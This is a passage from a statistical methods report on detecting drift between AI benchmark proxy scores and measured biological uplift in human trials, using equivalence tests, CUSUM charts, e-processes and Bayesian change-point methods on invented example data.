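| 2 and 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 and 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 and 4 | 2.4 |
| 10 and 10 | 1.3 |

With the invented residual standard deviation of 0.32, a shift of 2.4 standard deviations would multiply the odds ratio by 2.1.

In the invented eight-study sequence, the relationship shifted by one standard deviation after the fourth study. A t-test comparing the four residuals before the shift with the four after has only about 22% power to detect a shift of that size, but it does detect this one. The average residual rises by 1.1, and the estimated standard deviation is only 0.43, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. A test using the true standard deviation of 1 gives a p-value of 0.12. The t-test detected a real shift because the residuals happened to vary unusually little around their averages, but an evaluator who saw only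 the eight residuals could not know that.

The t-test also requires the evaluators to choose the date without looking at the residuals. They could, for example, choose the date a major new tool came out. If they instead tried every possible date and kept the one with the largest shift, their false-alarm rate would be far above 5%.

### What a test without an alarm can establish

If a drift test finds nothing significant, the proxy may still work, or the test may have been too weak to detect the drift. A nonsignificant result is weaker evidence that the proxy still works when the test has less power.

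*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should shift belief by dividing the probability of that result if the model is dangerous by its probability if the model is acceptable. For example, suppose a dangerous model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one to one in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.77, which is little better than no evidence.

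The same calculation works for drift. A test with 22% power and a 5% false-alarm rate raises no alarm 78% of the time if the proxy has drifted and 95% of the time if it has not. The absence of an alarm therefore multiplies the odds of drift by 0.82, which lowers a 50% probability of drift to 45%. For the absence of an alarm to cut the odds to a tenth, the test would need just over 90% power at the same false-alarm rate.

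A better approach is equivalence testing, which *Principles and Guidelines* suggests for studies where little or no effect is expected. Before seeing the results, the evaluators state the largest drift they could tolerate, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Since upward drift is the main danger, they can check the upper limit alone, which is called a non-inferiority test.

Suppose they decide that the proxy is still usable as long as the odds ratio is less than twice what the proxy predicts, which means a drift of less than 0.69 on the log scale. With four studies before and after, and the invented standard deviation of 0.32, the upper 95% limit is the estimated drift plus 0.43.

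| Estimated drift | Significant? | Upper limit | Largest plausible change in the odds ratio | Doubling excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 0.53 | 1.7-fold | Yes |
| 0.3 | No | 0.73 | 2.1-fold | No |

An ordinary test would not distinguish these two results, although only the first supports continued use of the proxy. If there were no drift, this design would rule out a doubling about 86% of the time.

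Two laboratory trials would provide much weaker assurance. If a repeat produced the same counts, the estimated change would be zero, but the upper limit would still allow a fivefold increase in the odds ratio for the core workflow and a 2.2-fold increase for cell culture.

Gupta and colleagues required uplift to be statistically significant as well as at least 10% of the grading scale, so a model is less likely to exceed their threshold when the study is small. They also adjusted for multiple comparisons, which reduced power further. Under equivalence testing, a developer would instead have to show that uplift was below 10% of the scale. A small study would usually fail to show this, so the developer would have a reason to recruit more people.

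Choosing how much drift to tolerate is the hard part. The survey by Parry and colleagues is one starting point, because it links hypothetical trial results to estimates of outbreak risk. But the middle half of the forecasters' original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so a tolerance based on the median would hide wide disagreement.

### Getting more information from each study

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report of the Los Alamos pilot, argues that people and settings vary too much for formal hypothesis tests, and that uplift studies should instead aim for detailed descriptions of how people use a model. In the pilot, three of the five people with a model completed the procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. The odds ratio is 6, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.35 to about 100. Close observation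 was clearly more useful than this estimate in such a small study. It revealed, for example, that an early version of the model told people to press buttons that did not exist. But a monitor still needs a number to compare with the proxy's prediction, and descriptions can only help explain the difference between the two.

Evaluators can gain statistical power by changing the outcome measure, the task or the way they divide participants. These changes reduce sampling noise but not the scatter between generations, which still limits how small a drift they can detect.

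Step-by-step outcomes make estimates more precise by counting partial progress. In the laboratory trial, 18 control participants and 22 model users reached an intermediate cloning milestone, while 14 control participants and 12 model users completed the task. Using the milestone reduces the standard error from 0.43 to 0.37, equivalent to recruiting about 36% more people. A scale with several steps can reduce it much further. If participants were spread evenly over six levels of progress, a standard formula for ordered outcomes gives a standard error of about 0.28 for a trial of this size, compared with 0.69 for completing the core workflow. Two such trials could then detect about a threefold change instead of a 15-fold one. The formula assumes that the model multiplies the odds of getting past each step by the same factor.

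That assumption may fail, and an attacker gains little from getting further through a procedure without finishing it. Model users in the laboratory trial were ahead at almost every step but not at completing the cloning task. Intermediate steps can also be hard to score. The original analysis counted 56 model users as having requested the right materials for cloning. Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks and found that only 33 had used the right materials in their last attempt. Many had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. If one study scored requests and the next scored use, the change in scoring could look like drift.

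The Los Alamos report recommends dividing a procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Everyone then contributes data on every segment, but researchers must give some participants an intermediate product that a real novice would have to make.

**Easier tasks** bring success rates closer to 50%. Cell culture did so in the laboratory trial, and computer-based tasks don't need a laboratory. But easier tasks may measure a different kind of uplift, as the much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift* suggests. They also stop being useful once nearly all model users succeed, because further improvements no longer show. Giving participants more time on the original tasks would also raise success rates and would be more realistic, but more expensive.

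The Los Alamos report recommends the opposite, a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Such a task makes it obvious when uplift first appears. It can also give a precise estimate of uplift in percentage points, because a control group that always fails adds almost no noise. It works poorly on the log-odds scale, where one chance success among the controls can change the result enormously. Evaluators who choose a very hard task should therefore fit the calibration line in percentage points from the start.

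Crossover designs have each person work both with and without the model, which removes differences in skill between people from the comparison. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5, a crossover study needs a quarter as many participants as one with separate groups. This saving depends on people not carrying what they learn in the first condition into the second. Someone who has learned a laboratory technique from a model cannot unlearn it before the control period, so the design suits short, separate tasks better than an eight-week project.

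Always putting the control period first avoids that problem but mixes the model's effect with the effect of extra working time. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement in the group that revised with it may have come from a second day of work. An extra group with two days of internet access but no model would have separated the two effects.

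**Unequal groups** reduce realism only slightly, but their gains are usually modest. They help most when success is much rarer in one group. If half of model users and 5% of controls succeed, the best split of 153 people is about 46 with the model and 107 without, which reduces the variance by 13% compared with an equal split. When success rates are as similar as those in the laboratory trial, an equal split is almost ideal.

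Sharing a control group between models further reduces the number of participants needed. METR notes that adding another model to the laboratory trial would be straightforward once participants had been recruited. Two models could then share one control group, which should be about 1.4 times as large as each model group. But if the control group did badly by chance, both models would appear to give more uplift than the proxy predicted. Evaluators who treated the two residuals as independent could count that one chance result as two separate signs of drift.

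## Cumulative sum charts and e-processes applied to proxy residuals

In the invented eight-study series, no residual reaches 1.96, but the last four are all well above zero. A rule that judges each study separately cannot use that pattern. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, point out the same weakness in the Shewhart chart, an early industrial quality-control tool that compares only the latest observation with a limit. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart as a remedy, which accumulates evidence across observations.

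### Page's rule

After each rerun, the evaluator adds the new standardized residual to a running sum, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and replaces any negative total with zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + residual - k)

The evaluator raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit h. Without drift, the residuals average zero, so subtracting k from each one tends to pull the sum down. After an upward shift larger than k, the sum rises on average. Resetting the sum at zero prevents a long run of reassuring results from building up a negative balance that later drift would have to cancel. The usual choice for k is half the shift the evaluator most wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

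| Rerun | Residual | Residual minus 0.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | -0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | -0.6 | -1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | -0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | -0.2 | -0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

With h = 2, the alarm comes at the eighth rerun, 18 months after the first study that the shift affected. With h = 4, there is no alarm in the series.

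### False alarms and delays in years

The average run length is the expected number of reruns before an alarm. Without drift it should be long, because every alarm is false, and after a shift it should be short. David Siegmund published a simple approximation in 1985, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) also uses:

average run length ≈ [exp(-2Δb) + 2Δb - 1] / (2Δ²)

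Here Δ is the true shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. If Δ is zero, the average run length is b². For h = 2 and no drift, Δ is -0.5 and b is 3.166, so the average run length is about 39 reruns. After a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is +0.5 and the average run length falls to 4.4 reruns.

| Limit h | Reruns between false alarms | Delay for a shift of 0.5 SD | Delay for 1 SD | Delay for 2 SD |
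|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 10.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 119 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 338 | 26.7 | 8.3 | 3.2 |

Siegmund's approximation is good enough for this purpose. For a chart with k = 0.5 and a limit of 5.07, it gives average run lengths of 1,011 without a change and 10.5 after a shift of one standard deviation. Tang and Han (2023), in *An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection*, ran a million simulations of the same chart and found 1,001 and 10.5.

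At two reruns a year, a limit of h = 2 gives a false alarm about every 20 years and takes 2.2 years to detect a one-standard-deviation shift. With h = 4, false alarms come 169 years apart, but detection takes 4.2 years. For a proxy that helps decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, h = 2 looks like the better choice. The higher limit would avoid an investigation every couple of decades, but it would also mean relying on a test that no longer works for two more years.

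The choice of k matters less. If evaluators used k = 0.25 and adjusted h to keep false alarms 39 reruns apart, the delay for a half-standard-deviation shift would fall only from 10.0 reruns to 9.6, and the delay for a full-standard-deviation shift would rise from 4.4 to 4.6. Evaluators who also want to detect downward drift can run a second chart on the residuals with their signs reversed, but the two charts would then give a false alarm about every 20 reruns.

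With h = 2, the chart runs for an average of 39 reruns before a false alarm, but run lengths vary about as much as their average. The chance of a false alarm is therefore roughly one in six within eight reruns and almost 40% within 20. A rule can also have a long average run length and still be useless over a short period. Tang and Han simulated a rule that in effect raises an alarm once the average of all observations so far is above zero. Its average run length without a change was about 1,000, and it detected a one-standard-deviation shift present from the start after an average of 1.25 observations. But about half of all sequences without a change trigger this alarm at the first observation. The average is long only because a few sequences run for an extremely long time, and the standard deviation of the run length was 43,017.

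### When the baseline is wrong

These figures assume that evaluators know the baseline, the average residual to expect when the proxy is working. In practice they estimate it from earlier anchor studies, and an average of four residuals has a standard error of half a standard deviation.

If the estimated baseline is half a standard deviation too low, every later residual is too high by the same amount, even without drift. This cancels the allowance k, so Δ is zero, and with h = 2 the average time between false alarms falls from 39 reruns to 10, or five years. If the baseline is half a standard deviation too high, the average time between false alarms rises to about 277 reruns, but the chart takes 10 reruns instead of 4.4 to detect a one-standard-deviation shift.

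An error this large would not be unusual. In the earlier calibration example, the standard error of the line at generation E's proxy score was 1.2 times the standard deviation of the residuals around a known line.

Averaging the run length over all possible baselines hides the problem. With four baseline studies and h = 2, this overall average is about 500 reruns, far above the intended 39. But half of evaluators would have a chart with an average run length below 39, and one in six would have one below 10. The overall average is high only because a few very insensitive charts almost never raise an alarm. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes the same effect in factories, where estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even as the average run length increases.

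Collecting more baseline data improves a chart's reliability surprisingly slowly. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied a CUSUM chart designed for an average run length of 100 and found that errors in the baseline still had a substantial effect with 1,000 past observations. They propose raising the control limit until the chart reaches the intended average run length with, for example, 90% probability. They find this limit by repeatedly resampling or simulating the baseline data and measuring how much the chart's performance varies.

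In their simulations, this protection slowed detection only modestly, but with four anchor studies it would slow detection much more. To be 90% sure that false alarms come at least 39 reruns apart on average, evaluators would need a limit of about 7.6. A one-standard-deviation shift would then take about 15 reruns, or almost eight years, to detect, even if the baseline were exactly right.

### Self-starting charts

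A self-starting chart needs no separate baseline study. It compares each new residual with the average and standard deviation of all the earlier ones, then adds the new residual to the baseline. Because a handful of residuals gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation, the chart converts each comparison from Student's t distribution to a standard normal value, which shrinks the extreme ones. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, give the formula for the nth residual:

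U = Φ⁻¹[F(W × √((n - 1)/n))]

W is the new residual minus the average of the earlier residuals, divided by the standard deviation of those earlier residuals. F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with n - 2 degrees of freedom, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If there is no drift and the residuals are independent and normal, the U values are independent and standard normal, so the usual limits and average run lengths apply after the warm-up.

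The table applies this to the invented series, with the first three reruns as the warm-up and k = 0.5.

| Rerun | Residual | Average of earlier residuals | Their standard deviation | U | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | -0.2 | 0.03 | 0.55 | -0.32 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | -0.03 | 0.46 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 1.63 | 2.34 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 2.35 |

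The sum passes 2 at the seventh rerun, one rerun earlier than in the chart that used the true baseline. The earlier crossing was luck, because the first four residuals had a standard deviation of 0.46 instead of the true 1, which made the fifth stand out.

The last row shows the method's main weakness. By the eighth rerun, three shifted residuals have entered the baseline and raised it to 0.47, so a residual of 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the sum. If drift does not trigger an alarm soon after it begins, it gradually raises the baseline and becomes harder to detect.

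Bourazas (2024), in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, simulated charts that gave a false alarm every 370 readings on average. When a half-standard-deviation shift came after only ten normal readings, the charts took between 266 and 332 more readings to detect it, hardly better than waiting for a false alarm. Prior information worth four observations reduced one chart's delay from 310 readings to 266. Bourazas calls the charts with the longest delays ineffective for short runs. With 100 normal readings and the best settings, the delay fell to about 45 readings, but an evaluator would need five years to collect even ten normal readings.

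Statisticians disagree about whether self-starting charts solve the baseline problem. In 2015, Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer argued that two people using the same method would have different false-alarm rates because their first few readings differ. Lombard and Hawkins reply that this is true only of people who keep the same initial readings after an alarm. Someone who collects new ones after each alarm will get the intended average run length over many restarts.

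Lombard and Hawkins are right about the mathematics, but their answer is little help in monitoring uplift. A new warm-up of three anchor studies takes 18 months, during which the chart cannot raise an alarm. Few evaluators will go through more than one or two warm-ups, so the average over many restarts is a poor guide to how their own chart will behave.

### Evidence as a bet

An e-process measures the evidence against "no change" and remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. It can be thought of as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the proxy has drifted by one standard deviation. After each rerun, the evaluator multiplies the money by the residual's probability density under that drift, divided by its density under no drift. For standardized residuals, this multiplier is exp(residual - 0.5).

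A residual of 1.6 triples the stake, and one of -0.6 cuts it to a third. If the proxy has not drifted, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair and no stopping rule can make it profitable on average. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses this property to define an e-process, whose expected value without a change is at most 1 under any stopping rule. The chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. This guarantee still holds if an evaluator brings the next study forward because the last residual looked worrying, or stops when funding runs out.

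The logarithm of the multiplier is the residual minus 0.5, which is the amount a CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 adds to its sum. The two methods therefore use the same evidence but handle the unknown date of the change differently. In the invented series, the value of a single bet placed at the first rerun falls to $0.12 by the fourth, before the drift begins, and recovers only to $1.22 by the eighth.

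The Shiryaev–Roberts sum avoids this loss by placing a new $1 bet at every rerun and adding up all the stakes. A simple formula updates the total:

new sum = multiplier × (old sum + 1)

Another approach divides a single dollar among the possible change dates. The gambler stakes 10 cents at the first rerun and 10% of the remaining cash at each later one, as if there were a 10% chance of drift beginning at each rerun. (Bayesian methods use a similar assumption to calculate the probability that drift has occurred.)

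| Rerun | Residual | Multiplier | Shiryaev–Roberts sum | Single dollar spread over dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 2 | -0.6 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| 4 | -0.2 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.82 | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 3.00 | 21.5 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.49 | 33.6 | 2.70 |

### Two guarantees about false alarms

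With a threshold of 20, the Shiryaev–Roberts sum raises an alarm at the seventh rerun, while the e-process that spreads its initial dollar over possible start times is still far from an alarm at the eighth. They differ because the same threshold gives them different guarantees.

Shin and colleagues call the Shiryaev–Roberts sum an e-detector. Without drift, its expected value when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of reruns, because the gambler pays in one dollar per rerun and the bets are fair. If the evaluator stops when the sum first reaches 20, the expected number of reruns is therefore at least 20, so false alarms are at least ten years apart on average. The true average is longer, about 36 reruns by a standard approximation, because the sum usually jumps past the threshold rather than landing exactly on it.

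The spread-out dollar is an e-process, and a threshold of 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. This guarantee is much stronger, but detection takes longer. After a one-standard-deviation shift, the typical multiplier is about 1.65, so the stake would need another four or five reruns to grow from $2.70 to $20. The delay is also longer for drift that begins later, because less of the original dollar remains to bet on it. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use stakes that shrink more slowly, so the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the date when drift begins.

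They also give a bound that suits a monitoring programme of fixed length. With a threshold of A, a Shiryaev–Roberts detector has at most an m/A chance of raising a false alarm within m reruns. For a threshold of 20 and eight reruns, the bound is a rather weak 40%. To keep the chance to at most 5% over eight reruns, evaluators could set the threshold at 160. The sum of 33.6 in the example would still be well below that.

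For routine monitoring, the average-run-length guarantee is probably more useful. If an alarm leads only to a closer look at the proxy, a false alarm every decade or two is tolerable. A lifetime guarantee makes more sense before a drastic step, such as publicly declaring that a proxy has failed.

Both guarantees fail if the baseline is wrong. If every residual is half a standard deviation too high, the average multiplier is 1.65 even without drift, so the gambler's wealth grows on average because of the baseline error. Replacing the residuals with the self-starting U values restores the guarantees, provided the residuals are independent and normal. In the example, this gives a Shiryaev–Roberts sum of 21.6 at the seventh rerun, but that result depends on the same lucky early residuals as before.

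Saha and Ramdas address the problem more directly, with a detector that assumes no particular baseline. For every possible baseline, it calculates the strength of the evidence against a constant average at that level and reports the smallest result. With one standard choice of its tuning parameter, the detector reaches only about 4.1 by the eighth rerun, below the threshold of 20. Even eight identical residuals would give 3.7. With so few studies, a constant baseline of about 0.8 fits the data almost as well as a shift does.

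E-detectors can also work without assuming that residuals are normal. Shin and colleagues analysed the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They set the threshold at 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, and detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. A bound as loose as 80 points requires cautious bets, so detecting a change takes many observations. A basketball team plays dozens of games a season, but eight anchor studies would be too few.

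### Updating after each participant

Monitoring surgeons poses a similar problem, but with far more data. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) uses records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. Patients' predicted risk of dying within 30 days ranged from 2.5% to 86%, so a simple count of deaths would mostly reflect which patients a surgeon received. For example, trainees' patients had a mortality rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.6% overall, but trainees operated on the easier cases.

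The risk-adjusted CUSUM gives each patient a score that depends on both the outcome and the predicted risk. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death in the lowest risk group adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a much higher risk, death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. Steiner and colleagues updated the chart after every operation. With their limit of 4.5, a false alarm would occur about once every 9,600 patients, or once every nine years at the centre they studied.

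Evaluators could easily copy this method. They would use the calibration line and the control group's results to predict each model user's chance of success. If the prediction was 50%, a success would add 0.29 to a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds, and a failure would subtract 0.41. A study with 133 model users would then provide 133 updates instead of one.

Most of that apparent gain is not real, because all the participants in a study use the same model generation. If that generation happens to explain laboratory steps unusually clearly for its proxy score, everyone does a little better than predicted, and the chart counts one shared deviation as 133 separate ones. Surgical patients also share a surgeon or a hospital, but the surgeon's performance is what that chart monitors. A proxy monitor tracks the relationship between proxy and uplift across generations, and each study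 provides only one data point for it.

Under the invented variances, an evaluator who ignored between-generation scatter in a study with 133 people per group would overstate each standardized residual by a factor of 1.3. This would raise a test's false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to 13%. With 1,000 people per group, the factor would be 2.4 and the false-alarm rate 42%. The error grows with study size because larger studies reduce sampling error but not between-generation scatter.

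Updating after each participant can still test whether the model in the current study gives more uplift than its proxy score implied, which could give an early warning about that model before the study ends. The evaluator should still add only one standardized residual per study to the drift chart.

Steiner and colleagues note that an alarm may come from risk factors missing from the model, and they want an independent clinician to examine the deaths that triggered it. Evaluators could also use risk adjustment to account for participants' training or experience with AI, so that recruiting a more skilled group does not look like drift.

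### Short sequences

If the distributions before and after a change are known, the CUSUM chart (Page's rule) has the shortest worst-case average delay of all rules with the same average run length. But this result concerns monitoring that can continue indefinitely, and many related results hold only as the average run length approaches infinity. For example, *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) proves that its method for shifts of unknown size is optimal in that limit, and assumes enough historical data to make errors in the baseline negligible.

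The formulas from this theory can be quite inaccurate when there are only a few reruns. The leading approximation for the delay divides the logarithm of the average run length by the average evidence per observation, which is 0.5 for a one-standard-deviation shift. For an average run length of 39, it predicts a delay of 7.3 reruns, while Siegmund's more detailed formula gives 4.4. General guarantees can also be loose. Halme, Poor and Koivunen (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions*, prove that a broad class of CUSUM rules has an average run length of at least exp(h). For h = 2, this lower bound is 7.4 reruns, about a fifth of the approximate value of 39 for the chart used here.

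Theory does not settle the choice between the CUSUM chart and the Shiryaev–Roberts sum either. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) found that CUSUM was better in the worst case, while Shiryaev–Roberts was better at detecting a change in the distant future after many restarts. The second result does not apply to an evaluator with only eight reruns.

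Han, Tsung and Xian (2019), in *Optimal Sequential Tests for Monitoring Changes in the Distribution*, proved that both methods are no longer optimal if the sequence has a fixed end and the limit stays constant. They restore optimality by working backwards from the last observation to calculate a separate limit for each one. In the simplest case, the limit is lowest at the end. Their simulations used 60 observations, which would take 30 years of uplift studies, but the principle applies to shorter plans. An evaluator with funding for eight reruns could lower the limit towards the eighth and use simulations to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole plan at, say, 10%. Those simulations should also vary the baseline, since an error of half a standard deviation there would probably matter more than how the limit changes between reruns.

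## Bayesian change-point detection with a handful of anchor studies

Bayesian change-point detection gives the probability that a proxy has drifted, which a CUSUM alarm does not. To use it, the evaluator must first assume how often proxies drift, and with eight anchor studies the resulting probability depends heavily on that assumption.

### Extending or restarting a run

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, divide a sequence into runs. Within a run, observations vary around a fixed average, and a change starts a new run with a new average. The run length is the number of observations since the last change. Nobody can observe it directly, so the method keeps a probability for every possible value and updates them all after each new residual:

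1. For each possible run length, predict the new residual from the earlier residuals in that run.
2. Find the predictive probability, which is the density that this prediction gave to the residual that actually occurred.
3. Divide the result between two outcomes: the run continues and grows by one, or it ends and the run length returns to zero.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

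The recursion is:

P(run grows to r + 1) ∝ P(r) × π(r) × (1 - H)

P(run restarts at 0) ∝ sum over all r of P(r) × π(r) × H

P(r) is the probability of run length r before the new residual, and π(r) is the predictive probability. H is the hazard, the prior chance of a change at each step. A constant H equals one divided by the average number of observations between changes.

The predictions for different starting points of the current run can be very similar. Suppose that each run's average comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that residuals vary around that average with variance 1. If the current run began at the fifth rerun of the invented series, the method predicts an eighth residual of 0.85, with a variance of 1.25. If nothing has changed since the series began, it predicts 0.41, with a variance of 1.13. The actual residual, 0.9, has a density of 0.36 under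 the first prediction and 0.34 under the second, so it barely helps to distinguish the two possibilities.

Both variances exceed 1 because the average of a run is uncertain. Halme and colleagues cite a proof that, for normal data, allowing for this uncertainty gives better predictions on average than treating the estimated average as exact.

### One possible change

The simplest case has at most one change. Residuals average 0 before it and 1 after it, with a variance of 1 throughout. The evaluator then needs to track only the odds that the change has happened. Xie and colleagues describe this calculation, which goes back to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev. Written in odds, it is:

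new odds = multiplier × (old odds + H) / (1 - H)

The multiplier is exp(residual - 0.5), as in the e-process. Here the change can come just before the new residual, whereas Adams and MacKay place it just after. For example, at the fifth rerun with a 10% hazard, the old odds are 0.15 and the multiplier is 1.82. The new odds are 1.82 × (0.15 + 0.10) / (1 - 0.10) = 0.51, which is a 34% probability that the change has occurred.

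| Rerun | Residual | Multiplier | Probability of change, 2% hazard | Probability of change, 10% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | -0.6 | 0.33 | 1% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | -0.2 | 0.50 | 2% | 13% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.82 | 8% | 34% |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 12% | 45% |
| 7 | 1.6 | 3.00 | 31% | 75% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.49 | 42% | 84% |

Two evaluators with the same eight results can report probabilities of 42% and 84% that a change has occurred, mostly because they assumed different hazards (the chance of a change at each rerun) before the first study. A 2% hazard implies a 15% chance of a change within eight reruns, and a 10% hazard implies 57%. The residuals multiply the odds of a change by about four in both cases.

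The calculation also gives the probability that the drift began at each rerun. With the 10% hazard, the fifth rerun is correctly the most probable start, but its probability is only 24%.

The assumed size of the shift matters almost as much as the hazard. An evaluator who does not know the size can give it a normal prior centred on zero.

| Assumed shift | 2% hazard | 10% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly +1 | 42% | 84% |
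| Unknown, standard deviation 1 | 21% | 66% |
| Unknown, standard deviation 3 | 12% | 49% |

The prior in the last row rules out very little, but it gives much of its probability to large shifts, which would have produced larger residuals than these. The data therefore provide weaker evidence of drift under this prior. An evaluator who chose it as a cautious way to stay open-minded about the size of the drift would be less likely to find any.

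Uncertainty about the baseline also lowers the probabilities. If the shift is exactly +1 but the evaluator estimated the baseline from four earlier studies, they fall to 28% and 74%.

Long series are much less sensitive to these choices. Adams and MacKay assumed one change per 250 observations for a series of 4,050 borehole measurements, and one per 1,000 weeks for 111 years of coal-mining disasters. With that many observations, the evidence for a large change can outweigh any reasonable prior. In the invented example, if the shift persisted, the evaluator with the 2% hazard would typically need about four more studies, or two years, to reach the 84% that the other evaluator reports now.

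### Where a hazard could come from

A hazard is easier to judge as a waiting time. At two reruns a year, a 10% hazard per rerun implies an even chance of drift within about 3.3 years, and a 2% hazard within about 17 years. Seventeen years seems far too long for an AI test, given how quickly models and the tools around them change, though this is a judgement.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how hard it was to separate the top five models on each of 60 text benchmarks. They classed 29 of the benchmarks as highly saturated, including 42.9% of those released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old.

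Converting these shares into a constant hazard gives inconsistent rates. If the newer benchmarks averaged one year old, the hazard would have to be about 24% per half-year for 42.9% of them to have saturated. For the oldest group, the hazard could be no more than 8%. One likely reason is selection, because developers stop reporting some benchmarks once they saturate, and the study mostly covered benchmarks still in use. The difference between age groups was also not statistically significant.

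The benchmark figures also cover only saturation, not how often other forms of drift occur. The figures are more useful for comparing proxies. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation among benchmarks with more questions and among those curated by experts, which could justify a somewhat lower hazard for a large, expert-curated test. They found no such advantage for private test sets, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

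Changes in training method are another source. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted those three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. One such break in roughly four years would suggest a hazard of about 12% per half-year. But a single event cannot establish a rate, and faster progress is not itself proxy drift, because proxy scores and uplift can both rise faster and stay on the same calibration line.

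Evaluators can also ask specialists how long they expect the calibration line to stay accurate, before showing them any residuals. If the median answer is n reruns, the hazard per rerun is 1 - 0.5^(1/n), so an answer of five years, or ten reruns, gives 6.7%. Specialists may disagree widely, as the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues did about outbreak risk, so evaluators should also run the calculation with the low and high answers.

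Evaluators can't learn the hazard from the anchor studies themselves. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) tunes it on a small sample of the series, but eight studies are too few to set any aside for tuning. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) instead gives the hazard a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of past steps with and without a change. Starting counts of 1 and 9 give an average hazard of 10% while allowing for a higher or lower value. In the one-change example with a shift of +1, this lowers the final probability from 84% to 77%. Counts of 1 and 49, which give an average hazard of 2%, lower it from 42% to 40%. The Beta distribution accounts for uncertainty about the hazard, but the starting counts still largely determine the result.

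### Raising the hazard at a known event

A constant hazard does not use what evaluators know about when changes are more likely. For example, if developers adopt a new training method between two reruns, the evaluator can set a higher hazard for that interval.

Climate researchers do this with temperature records, where moving a weather station or replacing an instrument can abruptly shift the readings. Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi (2015), in *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times*, start from a historical estimate of about six such events per century. By default, they assume about one change per 240 ordinary months and one per 48 months with an event in the station's log, so a change is about five times as likely in a documented month. Two of them had earlier found that the results stayed fairly stable when this ratio varied. But they were working with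 long monthly records, such as 114 years of temperatures from Tuscaloosa, Alabama.

Raising the hazard at one rerun to reflect an event such as a new training method helps considerably if the event is dated correctly and does little harm if it isn't. Suppose an evaluator uses a 2% hazard but raises it to 10% for the fifth rerun because of a new training method. The probability of a change by the eighth rerun rises from 42% to 63%. Raising the hazard to 30% for that one rerun gives 84%, the same as using 10% throughout. Raising it to 10% for the second rerun instead of the fifth gives 47%.

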